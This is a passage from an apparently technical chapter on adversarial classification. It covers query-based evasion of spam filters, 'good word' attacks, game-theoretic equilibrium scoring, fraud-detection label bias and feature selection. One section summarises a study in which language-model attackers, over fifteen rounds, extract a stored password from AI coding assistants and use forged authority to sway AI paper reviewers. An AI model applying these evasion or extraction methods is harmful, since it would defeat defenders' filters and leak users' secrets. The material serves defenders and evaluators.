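A test flight is slow and yields one answer. A spammer can put thousands of questions to a filter and choose each in the light of the last. Lowd and Meek built their 2005 model of reverse engineering around such an attacker, who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any others to see what happens. Each message $x$ has a cost $a(x)$, such as the number of words in which it differs from the spammer's ideal sales pitch. The attacker wants a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost,

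$$\min_{x:\,h(x)=\text{good}} a(x),$$

using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Finding a passing message close to the one the attacker wants to send is easier than reconstructing the filter. Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. They proved that finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works. But if every changed word counts equally, an attacker can efficiently find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from a message that passes and undoes every unnecessary difference from the message the attacker wants to send. It then looks for single changes that can replace two others, and stops when neither step helps. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*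 later extended such results to a wider family of classifiers, again without reconstructing the boundary between good and bad.

They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight separately from its frequency in spam and in good mail. The other used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights together to separate spam from good mail. With a vocabulary of 1,000 common words, the attacker had to change a median of 34 words to pass the naive Bayes filter, after about 25,000 queries, and 12 words to pass the maximum entropy filter, after about 10,000. These medians leave out the runs in which the attack could not start, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy across all vocabularies.

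In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek then looked for a list of words that would help many messages get through. The attacker swaps words between a passing message and a blocked one until the verdict flips, which yields a message that the filter only just blocks. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message one at a time to find the "good" ones, which get it through, and uses further queries to find the strongest. An attacker who cannot query the filter can guess by picking words that are common in news stories or ordinary English but rare in spam. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

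| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

On unaltered mail, with both filters set to block 10% of good messages, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other. Against an attacker who could query it, it was much weaker than the other filter. Choosing between them on a static test set would therefore have led to the wrong filter for that threat, but the right one against an attacker who could only guess. Whether 60,000 queries are worth making depends on how much spam the attacker can then get through. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for a list that gets 10 million emails through, but 10,000 possibly too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

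Lowd and Meek doubted that random errors in the filter's answers would help much, since an attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Retraining was more effective. The attacks had reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%, but after the filters trained on examples of the altered spam, they blocked about as much as they had originally. However, the spammer in this experiment kept using the old word list and didn't adapt to the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek say the benefit depends on defenders retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

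### Fifteen rounds against an AI agent

Attackers can now use a language model to do the trial and error. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) pits three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model reviews academic papers and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers every earlier attempt and reply, while the defender starts each round afresh. The defender is the agent itself rather than a separate detector, but repeated tries raise the attacker's chance of success in the same way.

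Each defender faced 315 of these contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising when the contests ended. These figures use a strict definition of success. A broader definition that also counts forbidden text elsewhere in the output raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152 out of 945 contests.

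The rise could come from repeated attempts alone, since a chance of success too small to show up in the first round can add up over 15 tries. To test whether learning also mattered, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 attempts either way. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests with memory and none of 36 without it. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The formula for independent tries can therefore understate the danger from an attacker who learns.

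Memory helped defenders as well. In another three-scenario test, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 against one with memory. Real attackers can often get around a defender's memory by opening a new session or account.

Attackers can also choose their target, and averages over scenarios don't show how much that helps. In a larger follow-up, attackers got the password out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests but out of Gemini in 3. Forged authority in the rebuttal worked on Gemini 26 times out of 60 and never on Opus. Attackers can reuse successful attacks too. When the researchers replayed 62 winning sequences, the sequences worked again on the same model 67% of the time and on a different model 12% of the time. These attackers improvised, and a program that searches systematically for the best attack might do better.

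### The attacks missing from the records

Defenders mostly keep records of the versions their classifier caught, so they have few records of the ones that passed, which are the ones attackers keep. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes this problem in insurance, where a company can establish fraud only in the claims it investigates. Fraudulent claims that it doesn't investigate stay in its files as honest ones.

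Let $m$ be the share of missed attacks that later come to light. The detection rate that the defender calculates from known attacks is then

$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)\,m}.$$

If a classifier catches 90% of attacks and one in ten missed attacks is later discovered, the detection rate calculated from the records is 98.9%. If attackers then learn what passes and the true rate drops to 50%, the calculated rate is still 91%. If missed attacks are never discovered, the calculated rate is 100% however many get through. Retraining on such records teaches the classifier to recognise the attacks it already catches and to treat the undiscovered ones as benign.

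Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: past decisions determine which outcomes anyone gets to see. With card payments the gap is reversed, and the defender knows more about misses than about false alarms. Customers eventually report a fraudulent payment that went through, but, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out, nobody learns whether a blocked payment was really fraudulent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections for biased samples often cannot solve the problem. These corrections give extra weight to labelled items that resemble the unlabelled ones, and such labelled items may not exist.

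A more direct remedy is to decide some cases at random. An insurer can investigate a random sample of claims, and a shop can approve a random sample of payments regardless of their scores. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that this means the shop knowingly lets some fraud through. Random investigation is also expensive when fraud is rare. If one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, an insurer has to investigate 10,000 at random to find about ten frauds.

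### General theories of people who react to a model

People other than spammers and fraudsters also adapt to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that has noticed that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses this to choose its pupils, parents can buy lots of books that nobody reads.

They model the situation as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier $f$ and a "Contestant" with features $x$ then changes them to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost $c(x,\Delta(x))$. Acceptance counts as $+1$ and rejection as $-1$, and the Contestant picks

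$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ f(y)-c(x,y).$$

The Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, so it changes its features only if that costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on the changed features to match the right answer for the original ones, and the best accuracy it can reach is called the strategic maximum. Suppose a school wants families with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, so the school should demand 140. Every family that started with more than 100 will then qualify, and no others will.

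This approach is hard to apply to security because honest people must react too. The school's rule works because deserving families buy the extra books, but honest senders of email don't study the spam filter, so a stricter threshold blocks more of their messages. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. But they assumed how hard it would be for spammers to adapt and simulated their response.

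Finding the Jury's best classifier is feasible when costs have a simple structure, as with the books, but in general even approximating it is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. The model assumes that the Contestant knows the classifier. Outsiders can learn it through trial queries, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust defence.

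Performative prediction, with its distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for each model $\theta$, is more general. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, it replaces assumptions about what people want with assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues used it to ask where repeated retraining leads. With $\ell$ for the loss on an item $z$, each round of retraining picks the best model for the data that the last one produced:

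$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once people had reacted to it. A stable model isn't necessarily optimal, because retraining doesn't account for how people would react to a model that hasn't been deployed.

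Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model, close to an optimal one, if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Without those conditions, it may never settle. Attackers who test what passes can easily violate the second condition, since a slight adjustment to a filter may make them all switch disguises. To predict the outcome, defenders then have to work out the attackers' best response from what each change would require the attackers to spend or give up.

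## Scoring a classifier after both sides have adapted

In the opening example, the two sides stopped adapting when infected computers were sending 115 emails a day. An evaluator who knows what each side stands to gain and lose can use game theory to predict this kind of equilibrium before the classifier is deployed. The classifier's error at that point is its equilibrium performance. The usefulness of this figure depends on how accurately the game-theoretic model describes attackers' goals and abilities, and on which side moves last in the model.

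### One attack and one reply

Dalvi and colleagues analyzed a game in which the defender and the spammer each move once. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that no spammer has altered. The spammer, who knows the filter, can then alter each message it blocks. Each change has a cost and lowers the message's suspicion score by a known amount, so the spammer looks for the cheapest combination that brings the score below the threshold. If that combination costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original.

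The defender then replies, knowing how the spammer chose. Write $A(x)$ for the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability of seeing a message $x'$ among altered spam is the total probability of all the originals that the spammer would have turned into it:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{bad}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{bad}).$$

The new filter uses this in place of the old probability. Dalvi and colleagues tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message in one scenario and replace up to 20 words with synonyms in another. The scoring penalized blocking a legitimate message ten times as heavily as missing spam.

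| Filter | Spammer's method | Spam missed (of 481) | Good mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 94 | 2 |
| Original | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Original | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Added words got every spam message past the original filter, and the adjusted filter undid the damage completely. But the adjusted filter was built after the spammer adapted, with exact knowledge of the spammer's method. It looks for messages with just enough innocent words to pass. Suppose the spammer adds a few more than necessary, so that the message would stay below the old threshold even with any one word removed. By the formula, no original spam would have led to such a message, so the adjusted filter lets it through, as the old one did.

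Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest classifications. The game never settled, and the filter's score alternated between two values. Words that spammers added became common in spam and stopped helping, so spammers dropped them. The filter then associated those words with legitimate mail again, and spammers went back to them. The researchers left open whether such games have an equilibrium in general. Computing one is usually hopeless because the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features, and they thought it highly unrealistic to assume that opponents play optimally.

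### A game that the attacker opens

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) sees it before replying. Here the attacker leads by choosing a transformation $T$ from a set $S$ of feasible ones. The defender observes the transformed items and refits the classifier to get $h_T$, the rule with the lowest expected misclassification cost against $T$. Each side knows the other's payoffs.

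Let $r(T,x)$ be the attacker's profit from a transformed item with features $x$ that gets past the classifier. Items that the classifier flags earn nothing. The attacker's expected gain from $T$, once the defender has replied, is

$$W(T) = \int_{x:\,h_T(x)=\text{good}} r(T,x)\,f_b^{T}(x)\,dx,$$

and the attacker chooses

$$T^e = \arg\max_{T\in S} W(T).$$

A heavier disguise usually gets more items past the classifier but earns the attacker less on each, because changing a feature reduces the profit by an amount called the penalty. The pair $(T^e, h_{T^e})$ is the equilibrium, and the error of $h_{T^e}$ on the transformed items is the classifier's long-run score. An equilibrium exists if $S$ is closed and bounded and $W$ is continuous. Several equilibria may earn the attacker the same amount but leave the defender with different errors. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest reporting the average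 or the largest error in that case.

The integral rarely has a neat solution, because the region that the classifier passes changes with $T$. They therefore estimate it by Monte Carlo integration, which means averaging over random samples. For a given $T$, they draw $m$ transformed bad items $x_1,\dots,x_m$, refit the classifier, add up the profits from the items that pass, and divide by $m$:

$$W(T)\approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(T,x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h_T(x_i)=\text{good}].$$

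To find the best $T$, they use simulated annealing, a search method modelled on how physical systems cool. It starts from the best of a few random transformations and keeps trying neighbouring ones. If a neighbour has a higher $W$, the search moves there. If not, it still moves with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{W(T_{\text{new}})-W(T_{\text{current}})}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. After a few hundred trials, the program multiplies $\tau$ by a number below 1 and continues. At first it accepts almost any move and so can leave a local peak, while later it accepts little except improvements. It keeps a record of the best transformation found.

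The search is slow because every trial requires refitting the classifier. For their experiments with one feature, the researchers instead tried every value on a fine grid. A random search can also miss the best value for the attacker. In one of their examples, multiplying the feature of bad items by exactly 0.6 gives it the same distribution as in good items. The classifier can no longer tell the two apart and passes everything, so the attacker's gain is 1. A random search would almost never try exactly 0.6, and just above it the gain is only about 0.68.

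### One feature, worked by hand

The simplest of these games can be solved by hand. Suppose a filter checks for a blacklisted phrase, which appears in 80% of bad messages and 10% of good ones. Bad messages make up 80% of all messages. The defender's loss is 1 for a miss and 3 for a false positive. The attacker removes the phrase from a bad message with probability $T$, so a share $0.8(1-T)$ of bad messages still contain it.

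The defender should block messages with the phrase if passing them would cost more than blocking them:

$$0.8\times0.8(1-T) > 3\times0.2\times0.1, \quad\text{or}\quad T<\tfrac{29}{32}.$$

The same comparison for messages without the phrase gives

$$0.8\,(0.2+0.8T) > 3\times0.2\times0.9, \quad\text{or}\quad T>\tfrac{19}{32}.$$

When $T$ is at most 19/32, the filter blocks only messages with the phrase. Between 19/32 and 29/32, it blocks everything. Above 29/32, spammers use the phrase so rarely that it is a sign of good mail.

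In this example a bad message that never had the phrase earns 3 if it passes. Removing the phrase makes a message less persuasive, so one that gets through this way earns only $3^{(1-T)/2}$, which is between 1 and 1.73. Up to 19/32, the attacker's gain per bad message is therefore

$$W(T) = 0.2\times3 + 0.8\,T\,3^{(1-T)/2}.$$

The attacker's gain rises from 0.6 at $T=0$ to 1.19 at $T=19/32$. If $T goes any higher, the filter blocks everything and the attacker gains nothing. Beyond $T=29/32$ the gain never exceeds about 0.13, so the attacker stops at $T=19/32$.

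At that point the filter misses 67.5% of bad messages instead of 20%, and its accuracy has fallen from 82% to 44%. Its expected cost per message has risen from 0.22 to $0.8\times0.675+3\times0.2\times0.1$, or 0.60. Blocking all mail would have the same expected cost, $3\times0.2$, so the attacker has removed the phrase just often enough that the defender gains nothing by checking for it.

A defender who is very reluctant to block good mail leaves attackers freer to change their messages. Suppose the penalty for a false positive is now 6. Blocking messages without the phrase is then never worthwhile, so the attacker no longer risks having everything blocked. The attacker keeps removing the phrase until $T=13/16$, when the defender's best choice is to pass even the messages that contain it. The filter then passes everything, its accuracy is 20%, and the attacker's gain is 1.59.

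Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also varied the attacker's penalty for removing the phrase, with the cost of a false positive set back to 3. The equilibrium hardly changed until the penalty reached about seven eighths of the profit from a message. Under the heaviest penalty they tried, the attacker removed the phrase only about 23% of the time, and the filter missed 38% of bad messages, at a cost of 0.37 per message.

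### How large a penalty has to be

Their experiments with bell curves show a sharper threshold. The feature averages 5 in good items and 1 in bad ones, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, and 35% of items are bad. The attacker multiplies the feature of every bad item by $T$. The attacker earns 1 for each item that passes, minus a penalty $a$ for each unit of change to that item.

Before either side adapts, the best classifier has an error of 0.22% if both kinds of mistake count equally, and 0.41% if a false positive counts ten times as much as a miss. At equilibrium, for penalties between 0 and 0.2, the graphs show errors of roughly 17% to 23%, with the attacker multiplying the feature by about 3 or 4. Once the penalty passes 0.2, the error drops steeply, and by 0.7 it is close to its original level. Making an average bad item look like an average good one requires a change of 4 units,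 which uses up the attacker's whole profit at a penalty of 0.25. Raising the penalty helps the defender little when it is well below that level, or when it is well above it and the error is already low.

The graphs also show that an attacker who changes its items only slightly may be doing well. When false positives are penalized heavily, the classifier lets through more items, both legitimate and malicious, so the attacker needs to disguise its items less and earns more on each one. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore judge classifiers by their error and cost at equilibrium, not by how much the attacker changed its items.

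An error of about 20% is a hundred times the original figure, but the attacker is still restricted. Multiplying the feature by 4 also multiplies its spread by 4, which makes many bad items easy to catch. An attacker who could reshape the distribution of bad items freely and without penalty would make it identical to that of good items. The best classifier would then pass everything and have an error of 35%.

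### Worst-case scores

A more cautious method, minimax, scores the classifier against whichever transformation causes the most damage, however much the attacker would lose by using it. It agrees with the Stackelberg solution if the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. With penalties the game is no longer zero-sum, because they take profit away from the attacker without giving it to the defender. In the example of the blacklisted phrase, the defender loses 0.60 per message in the worst case whatever the penalty, but only 0.37 at equilibrium under the heaviest penalty.

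Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues report a similar gap in a test with two features, where the error was 0.1113 in the worst case and 0.0562 at equilibrium. The worst-case error can never be lower than the equilibrium error, so the direction of the gap is certain, but its size is not. With the distributions they print, even the best possible classifier would have an error of at least 0.07 at the equilibrium they found. The reported 0.0562 is exactly half the attacker's gain and probably isn't the full error.

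A lender who prepares for attacks that nobody would profit from might raise interest rates for everyone and lose good borrowers, a case that Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues examine with real loan data. However, the worst-case score doesn't require an estimate of the penalty. In the bell-curve experiments, an evaluator who can't tell whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.7 doesn't know whether the long-run error is near 20% or near zero. Reporting the equilibrium for a range of penalties, with the worst case at one end, would at least show that uncertainty.

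### Random thresholds

In the Stackelberg game, the defender sees the attacker's move and doesn't need to be unpredictable. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied a game in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, as in the base-rate game, and criticised Dalvi and colleagues for letting each player adapt only once.

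An attack $v$ earns its author a reward $R(v)$, even if the defender detects it, but detection costs the attacker $c_d$ in lost future business. Let $p$ be the probability that the defender faces an attacker rather than an ordinary user. The payoffs are

$$U_A = R(v) - c_d\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ detected}], \qquad U_D = -U_A - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{FP}\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

In most cases neither side can settle on a single choice. Attackers would stay just below a fixed threshold, as the malware authors did, and the defender would block any attack that was always the same. The defender therefore picks a threshold at random each time and applies it to the reward an attacker would earn from the observed behaviour. Detection then becomes more likely as the reward grows, at a rate that cancels the extra reward. For example, suppose an attacker loses 10 if detected, and attacks can earn 2, 4 or 6. If the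 defender detects them with probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, each leaves the attacker with 2 on average. The defender produces these probabilities by flagging everything worth 4 or more a fifth of the time, flagging only what is worth 6 another fifth of the time, and flagging nothing the rest of the time.

The attackers imitate honest users, but only in the more profitable kinds of behaviour. They use each attack that risks detection in proportion to how often honest users do the same thing.

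The false-alarm term in $U_D$ depends only on the defender's choice. Whatever rule the defender uses, the attacker's best reply is therefore also the one that hurts the defender most, so the game can be solved as if it were zero-sum. The defender's equilibrium strategy then guarantees a minimum payoff against any attacker, as the random strategy did in the game about base rates.

The guarantee depends on the payoffs being right. Dritsoula and colleagues say theirs don't fit ordinary spam filtering, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. Their payoffs fit cases where detection comes late, such as a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it.

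### Attackers whose payoffs are unknown

All the models so far assume that the defender knows what attackers want. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, though they expected each side to be able to make a rough guess. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues argue that defenders can sometimes measure what attackers want, for instance by how much money a fraudulent borrower spends on improving a credit profile or how much less spam a piece of malware sends. The profit from an attack is harder to observe than what the attacker spends or gives up, and different attackers may have different aims.

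Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, relaxed the assumption by supposing that there are several types of attacker. The defender knows the payoffs of each type but not which type is attacking. An attack $v$ earns type $i$ an amount $w_i(v)$ if undetected and costs it $\ell_i(v)$ if detected, so the model also covers spam and bank fraud, where detected attacks may earn nothing. Let $M_i$ be the most that the defender lets type $i$ earn on average. The best detection probability turns out to be the lowest one that keeps every type within its limit:

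$$\pi(v)=\max\left\{0,\ \max_i \frac{w_i(v)-M_i}{w_i(v)+\ell_i(v)}\right\}.$$ The defender therefore has to choose only one number for each type, however many features there are, and can find good values from a labelled sample without knowing the base rate or how common each type is.

They illustrated this with 284,807 card payments from 2013, replacing the real fraudsters with a model of one who keeps the money if a payment goes through and gets nothing otherwise. For a payment of $A$ euros, the formula reduces to a detection probability of $1-M/A$, or 0 if $A$ is below $M$. The bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time if blocking an honest payment costs it 0.6% of the payment's value, and about 10% of the time if blocking costs 7.4%. For any payment above $M$, the fraudster gains $M$ per attempt on average, which is about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second. Because the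 fraudster was invented, the example illustrates the strategy but does not test how well it would work.

The model still requires a complete list of types and their payoffs, and it assumes that every attacker calculates correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces that calculation with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities. The paper proves that an equilibrium still exists if the functions involved are continuous and both sides choose from closed and bounded sets. The proof doesn't show whether real fraudsters behave this way, or how far their biases would move the equilibrium.

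### What each side is allowed to do

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues let the defender refit the classifier but not replace it with another type, reasoning that adjusting a model takes far fewer resources than switching to a new one. This restriction is reasonable for predicting what will happen to a particular product, but it can make the defender look weaker than necessary. Roussillon and Loiseau put no limit on the form of the classifier and found that the best one depends on the attacker's payoffs, so a linear classifier is generally not the best choice unless the payoffs are also linear.

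Restrictions on the attacker have the opposite effect. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019), the defender uses a linear support vector machine, which separates good from bad with a straight boundary, and must keep the false positive rate below a set limit. The attacker faces no penalty for changing bad items but must keep the average squared size of the changes below an attack budget, $\epsilon$. The two sides' success rates on bad items therefore add up to 1. Farokhi looks for the equilibrium by having the two sides take turns making their best reply. But the attacker may apply only linear changes and random noise, and Farokhi notes that one with more freedom could do more harm.

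An evaluator who sets a budget must decide what size of change is realistic, and can then measure how much damage an attacker can do with changes of that size. If the evaluator uses a penalty instead, the model can predict the size, provided that the evaluator has the profits right. In both cases, the equilibrium error depends on the moves each side is permitted, and adding moves to either side would change it.

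### The advantage of moving last

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the defender the last move. They argue that defenders do retune their classifiers when the data change, and that the defender has already made a move by choosing the features and the type of classifier. Other researchers still have the attacker move first and the defender respond, as in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), which concerns methods for finding groups within networks.

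In a zero-sum game, moving last can only help. Let $L(h,T)$ be the defender's loss, which is also the attacker's gain. For any particular rule $h'$ and transformation $T'$,

$$\min_h L(h,T') \;\le\; L(h',T') \;\le\; \max_T L(h',T).$$

The left side is the loss of a defender who sees $T'$ and then picks the best rule. The right side is the loss of a defender who commits to $h'$ and then faces the best attack on it. Since this holds for every $h'$ and $T'$, it holds when both sides choose theirs as well as possible:

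$$\max_T\min_h L(h,T)\;\le\;\min_h\max_T L(h,T).$$

A score that gives the defender the last move is therefore never worse than one that gives it to the attacker, and it may be much better. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) note in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the two scores are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium. Allowing random strategies often creates one, which is why randomising removed the attacker's advantage in the base-rate game.

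The blacklisted-phrase example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the filter keeps blocking messages with the phrase and the attacker moves once more. Without the threat that the filter will block everything, the attacker's gain keeps rising with $T$, so the attacker removes the phrase from every message.

| Situation | Phrase removed | Bad messages missed | Accuracy | Cost per message |
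|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adapted | Never | 20% | 82% | 0.22 |
| Defender moves last | 59% of the time | 67.5% | 44% | 0.60 |
| Attacker moves last | Always | 100% | 18% | 0.86 |

A defender who foresaw the outcome in the last row would block all mail and take a loss of 0.60, so moving first doesn't hurt a well-prepared defender here. But anyone who bought the filter for its 44% equilibrium accuracy could end up with 18% accuracy.

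Under the heaviest penalty, the attacker removes the phrase 23% of the time whether or not the defender can still react, because removing it more often would lose money. An evaluator can check whether the defender's ability to react matters by freezing the classifier at its equilibrium setting and letting the attacker choose again. If the attacker then does better, only the expected reaction was stopping the attacker from doing so before, and the score depends on the defender reacting in time.

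The inequality can fail in games that aren't zero-sum, where a player can sometimes gain by committing first. Suppose the penalty is the original, lighter one and the defender announces that the filter will block a random 40% of messages with the phrase and pass all others. Keeping the phrase then earns the attacker more than removing it, so the attacker changes no messages. The defender's loss is 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 from moving last.

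Zrnic and colleagues found examples where both sides prefer the defender to move last. In one, people can shift their features by up to $B$ to raise their score from a linear model. With $B=3$ and a feature whose true effect has size 1, people shift by the full 3 units if the defender moves first, so the defender does best to give the feature little weight. The model's excess loss is then 0.45, and people raise their scores by only 0.3. If people move first, knowing that the defender will refit the model, they shift by only 1 unit so that the feature keeps more of its weight. The excess loss falls to 0.25, and the gain in scores rises to 0.5.

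They also argue that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers are in effect the leaders, since the filter will catch up before they change again. If the filter stays the same for months, the company leads and the spammers follow. The Stackelberg model in which the defender moves last therefore assumes that the defender adapts faster than the attacker. This assumption suits a large email provider that quickly learns which messages were spam better than it suits a bank that hears of a fraud weeks later. It fits badly when attackers can test thousands of versions between updates.

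Recent work on attacks against image classifiers often treats the defender as the leader, who moves first. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) do so for attackers who can inspect or query the model, since these attackers can react to what the defender has built. The paper concentrates on attackers who can do neither and must prepare altered images on their own substitute model. These attackers have to guess whether the target is an ordinary model or one hardened against such images.

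Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks and 181 models. On a standard set of small images, attacks prepared on ordinary substitutes reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49 percentage points more than attacks prepared on the best hardened substitute. Against hardened targets, even the least effective hardened substitute beat the ordinary ones, by about 5 points. An attacker who learns only whether the target is hardened can choose the better kind of substitute, and the researchers found that this alone is sometimes enough to make the defender worse off. Most earlier tests used only ordinary substitutes, even against hardened targets, and so measured the defences against attackers who had chosen the less effective kind.

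## Choosing features by how well they hold up to manipulation

A feature can separate good items from bad ones very well in existing data and still be easy to fake. A blacklisted phrase may be the best sign of spam in last month's mail, but a spammer can easily delete it. Ordinary feature selection ranks features by how well they separate the two classes today, so it can lead a defender to rely on the features that attackers will change first. Using every feature would avoid the choice, but features cost money to collect, since somebody has to keep a blacklist of internet addresses up to date, for example. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore used their equilibrium analysis to predict which features would still be worth having after attackers had adapted.

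### Ranking features by their equilibrium error

Let $A$ be a set of features, and let $e_A(T)$ be the error of the best classifier that uses only those features after the attacker has applied the transformation $T$. Ordinary selection looks for the set with the lowest error before any transformation. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues look for the set with the lowest error at the equilibrium transformation $T_A^e$:

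$$A^* = \arg\min_A\ e_A(T_A^e).$$

If the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the expected misclassification cost can take the place of the error.

They illustrate this with three features, of which the defender can use only one. Half of all items are bad. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 in good items. A bad item that passes earns the attacker 1, minus a penalty for each unit of change.

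| Feature | Average in bad items | Penalty per unit | Error before manipulation | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature has the lowest error at the start and the highest at equilibrium. The first has the heaviest penalty, so the attacker gains nothing by changing it. But the second feature is the best choice, because it separates the classes better than the first, and its penalty is high enough that the attacker benefits from undoing only a little of that separation.

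The third feature is still useful, even though the attacker can change it without penalty, because the attacker may only multiply values by a constant. Halving them, for example, gives the bad items an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They then form a narrow cluster, and the best classifier flags everything between about 1.4 and 3.3. It still catches 89% of the bad items but also flags 34% of the good ones, so most of the damage comes from false positives.

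If an attacker could instead subtract 3 from every value, the bad items would become identical to the good ones and the third feature would be worthless. At the same penalties, an attacker who could subtract any fixed amount would take about 0.8 off the second feature, raising its error to about 20%. The first feature would stay at 16% and become the best choice. A ranking by equilibrium error therefore depends on which changes the evaluator thinks attackers can make, as well as on the penalties for those changes.

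### Solving for one feature at a time

With $q$ features there are $2^q-1$ possible sets, and finding the exact equilibrium for each would take too long. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues propose a shortcut for classifiers that weigh the probabilities of good and bad. It assumes that the features are independent and that the attacker's profit is a sum of separate amounts, one for each feature. The classifier then passes an item if the product of $q$ numbers is at most 1, where the number for feature $j$ is

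$$y_j=\left(\frac{c_{FN}\,p_b}{c_{FP}\,p_g}\right)^{1/q}\frac{f_{b,j}^{T_j}(x_j)}{f_{g,j}(x_j)}.$$

A value of $y_j$ above 1 means that feature $j$ counts against the item. If no feature counts against it, the item certainly passes. The shortcut looks only at that condition and picks the most profitable change to each feature separately:

$$T_j^a=\arg\max_{T_j}\int_{y_j\le 1} r_j(T_j,x_j)\,f_{b,j}^{T_j}(x_j)\,dx_j.$$

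The evaluator then applies all these changes together, refits the classifier on the full set of features and measures its error, so the defender still moves last. The shortcut doesn't account for the fact that a very innocent value of one feature can offset a suspicious value of another.

In a test with two independent features, the shortcut found a transformation that gave the attacker 98% of the highest possible gain, compared with 94% when the features were correlated. In another test it reached only 60%, because it multiplied one feature by 4.1 when the best choice was 7. The shortcut can never overstate the attacker's highest gain, since the attacker can use any transformation the shortcut finds. But it can badly understate that gain, so a feature set that looks safe may not be.

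### Good starters that finish badly

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues used the shortcut to compare all 31 sets that can be made from five simulated features. Bad items made up 30% of the total, so a classifier that passed everything would have an error of 30%. The table shows which sets of one, two and three features had the lowest error before manipulation and which had the lowest afterwards.

| Number of features | Best before manipulation | Its error before and after | Best after manipulation | Its error before and after |
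|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 4.8%, then 30.0% | 1 | 15.0%, then 15.2% |
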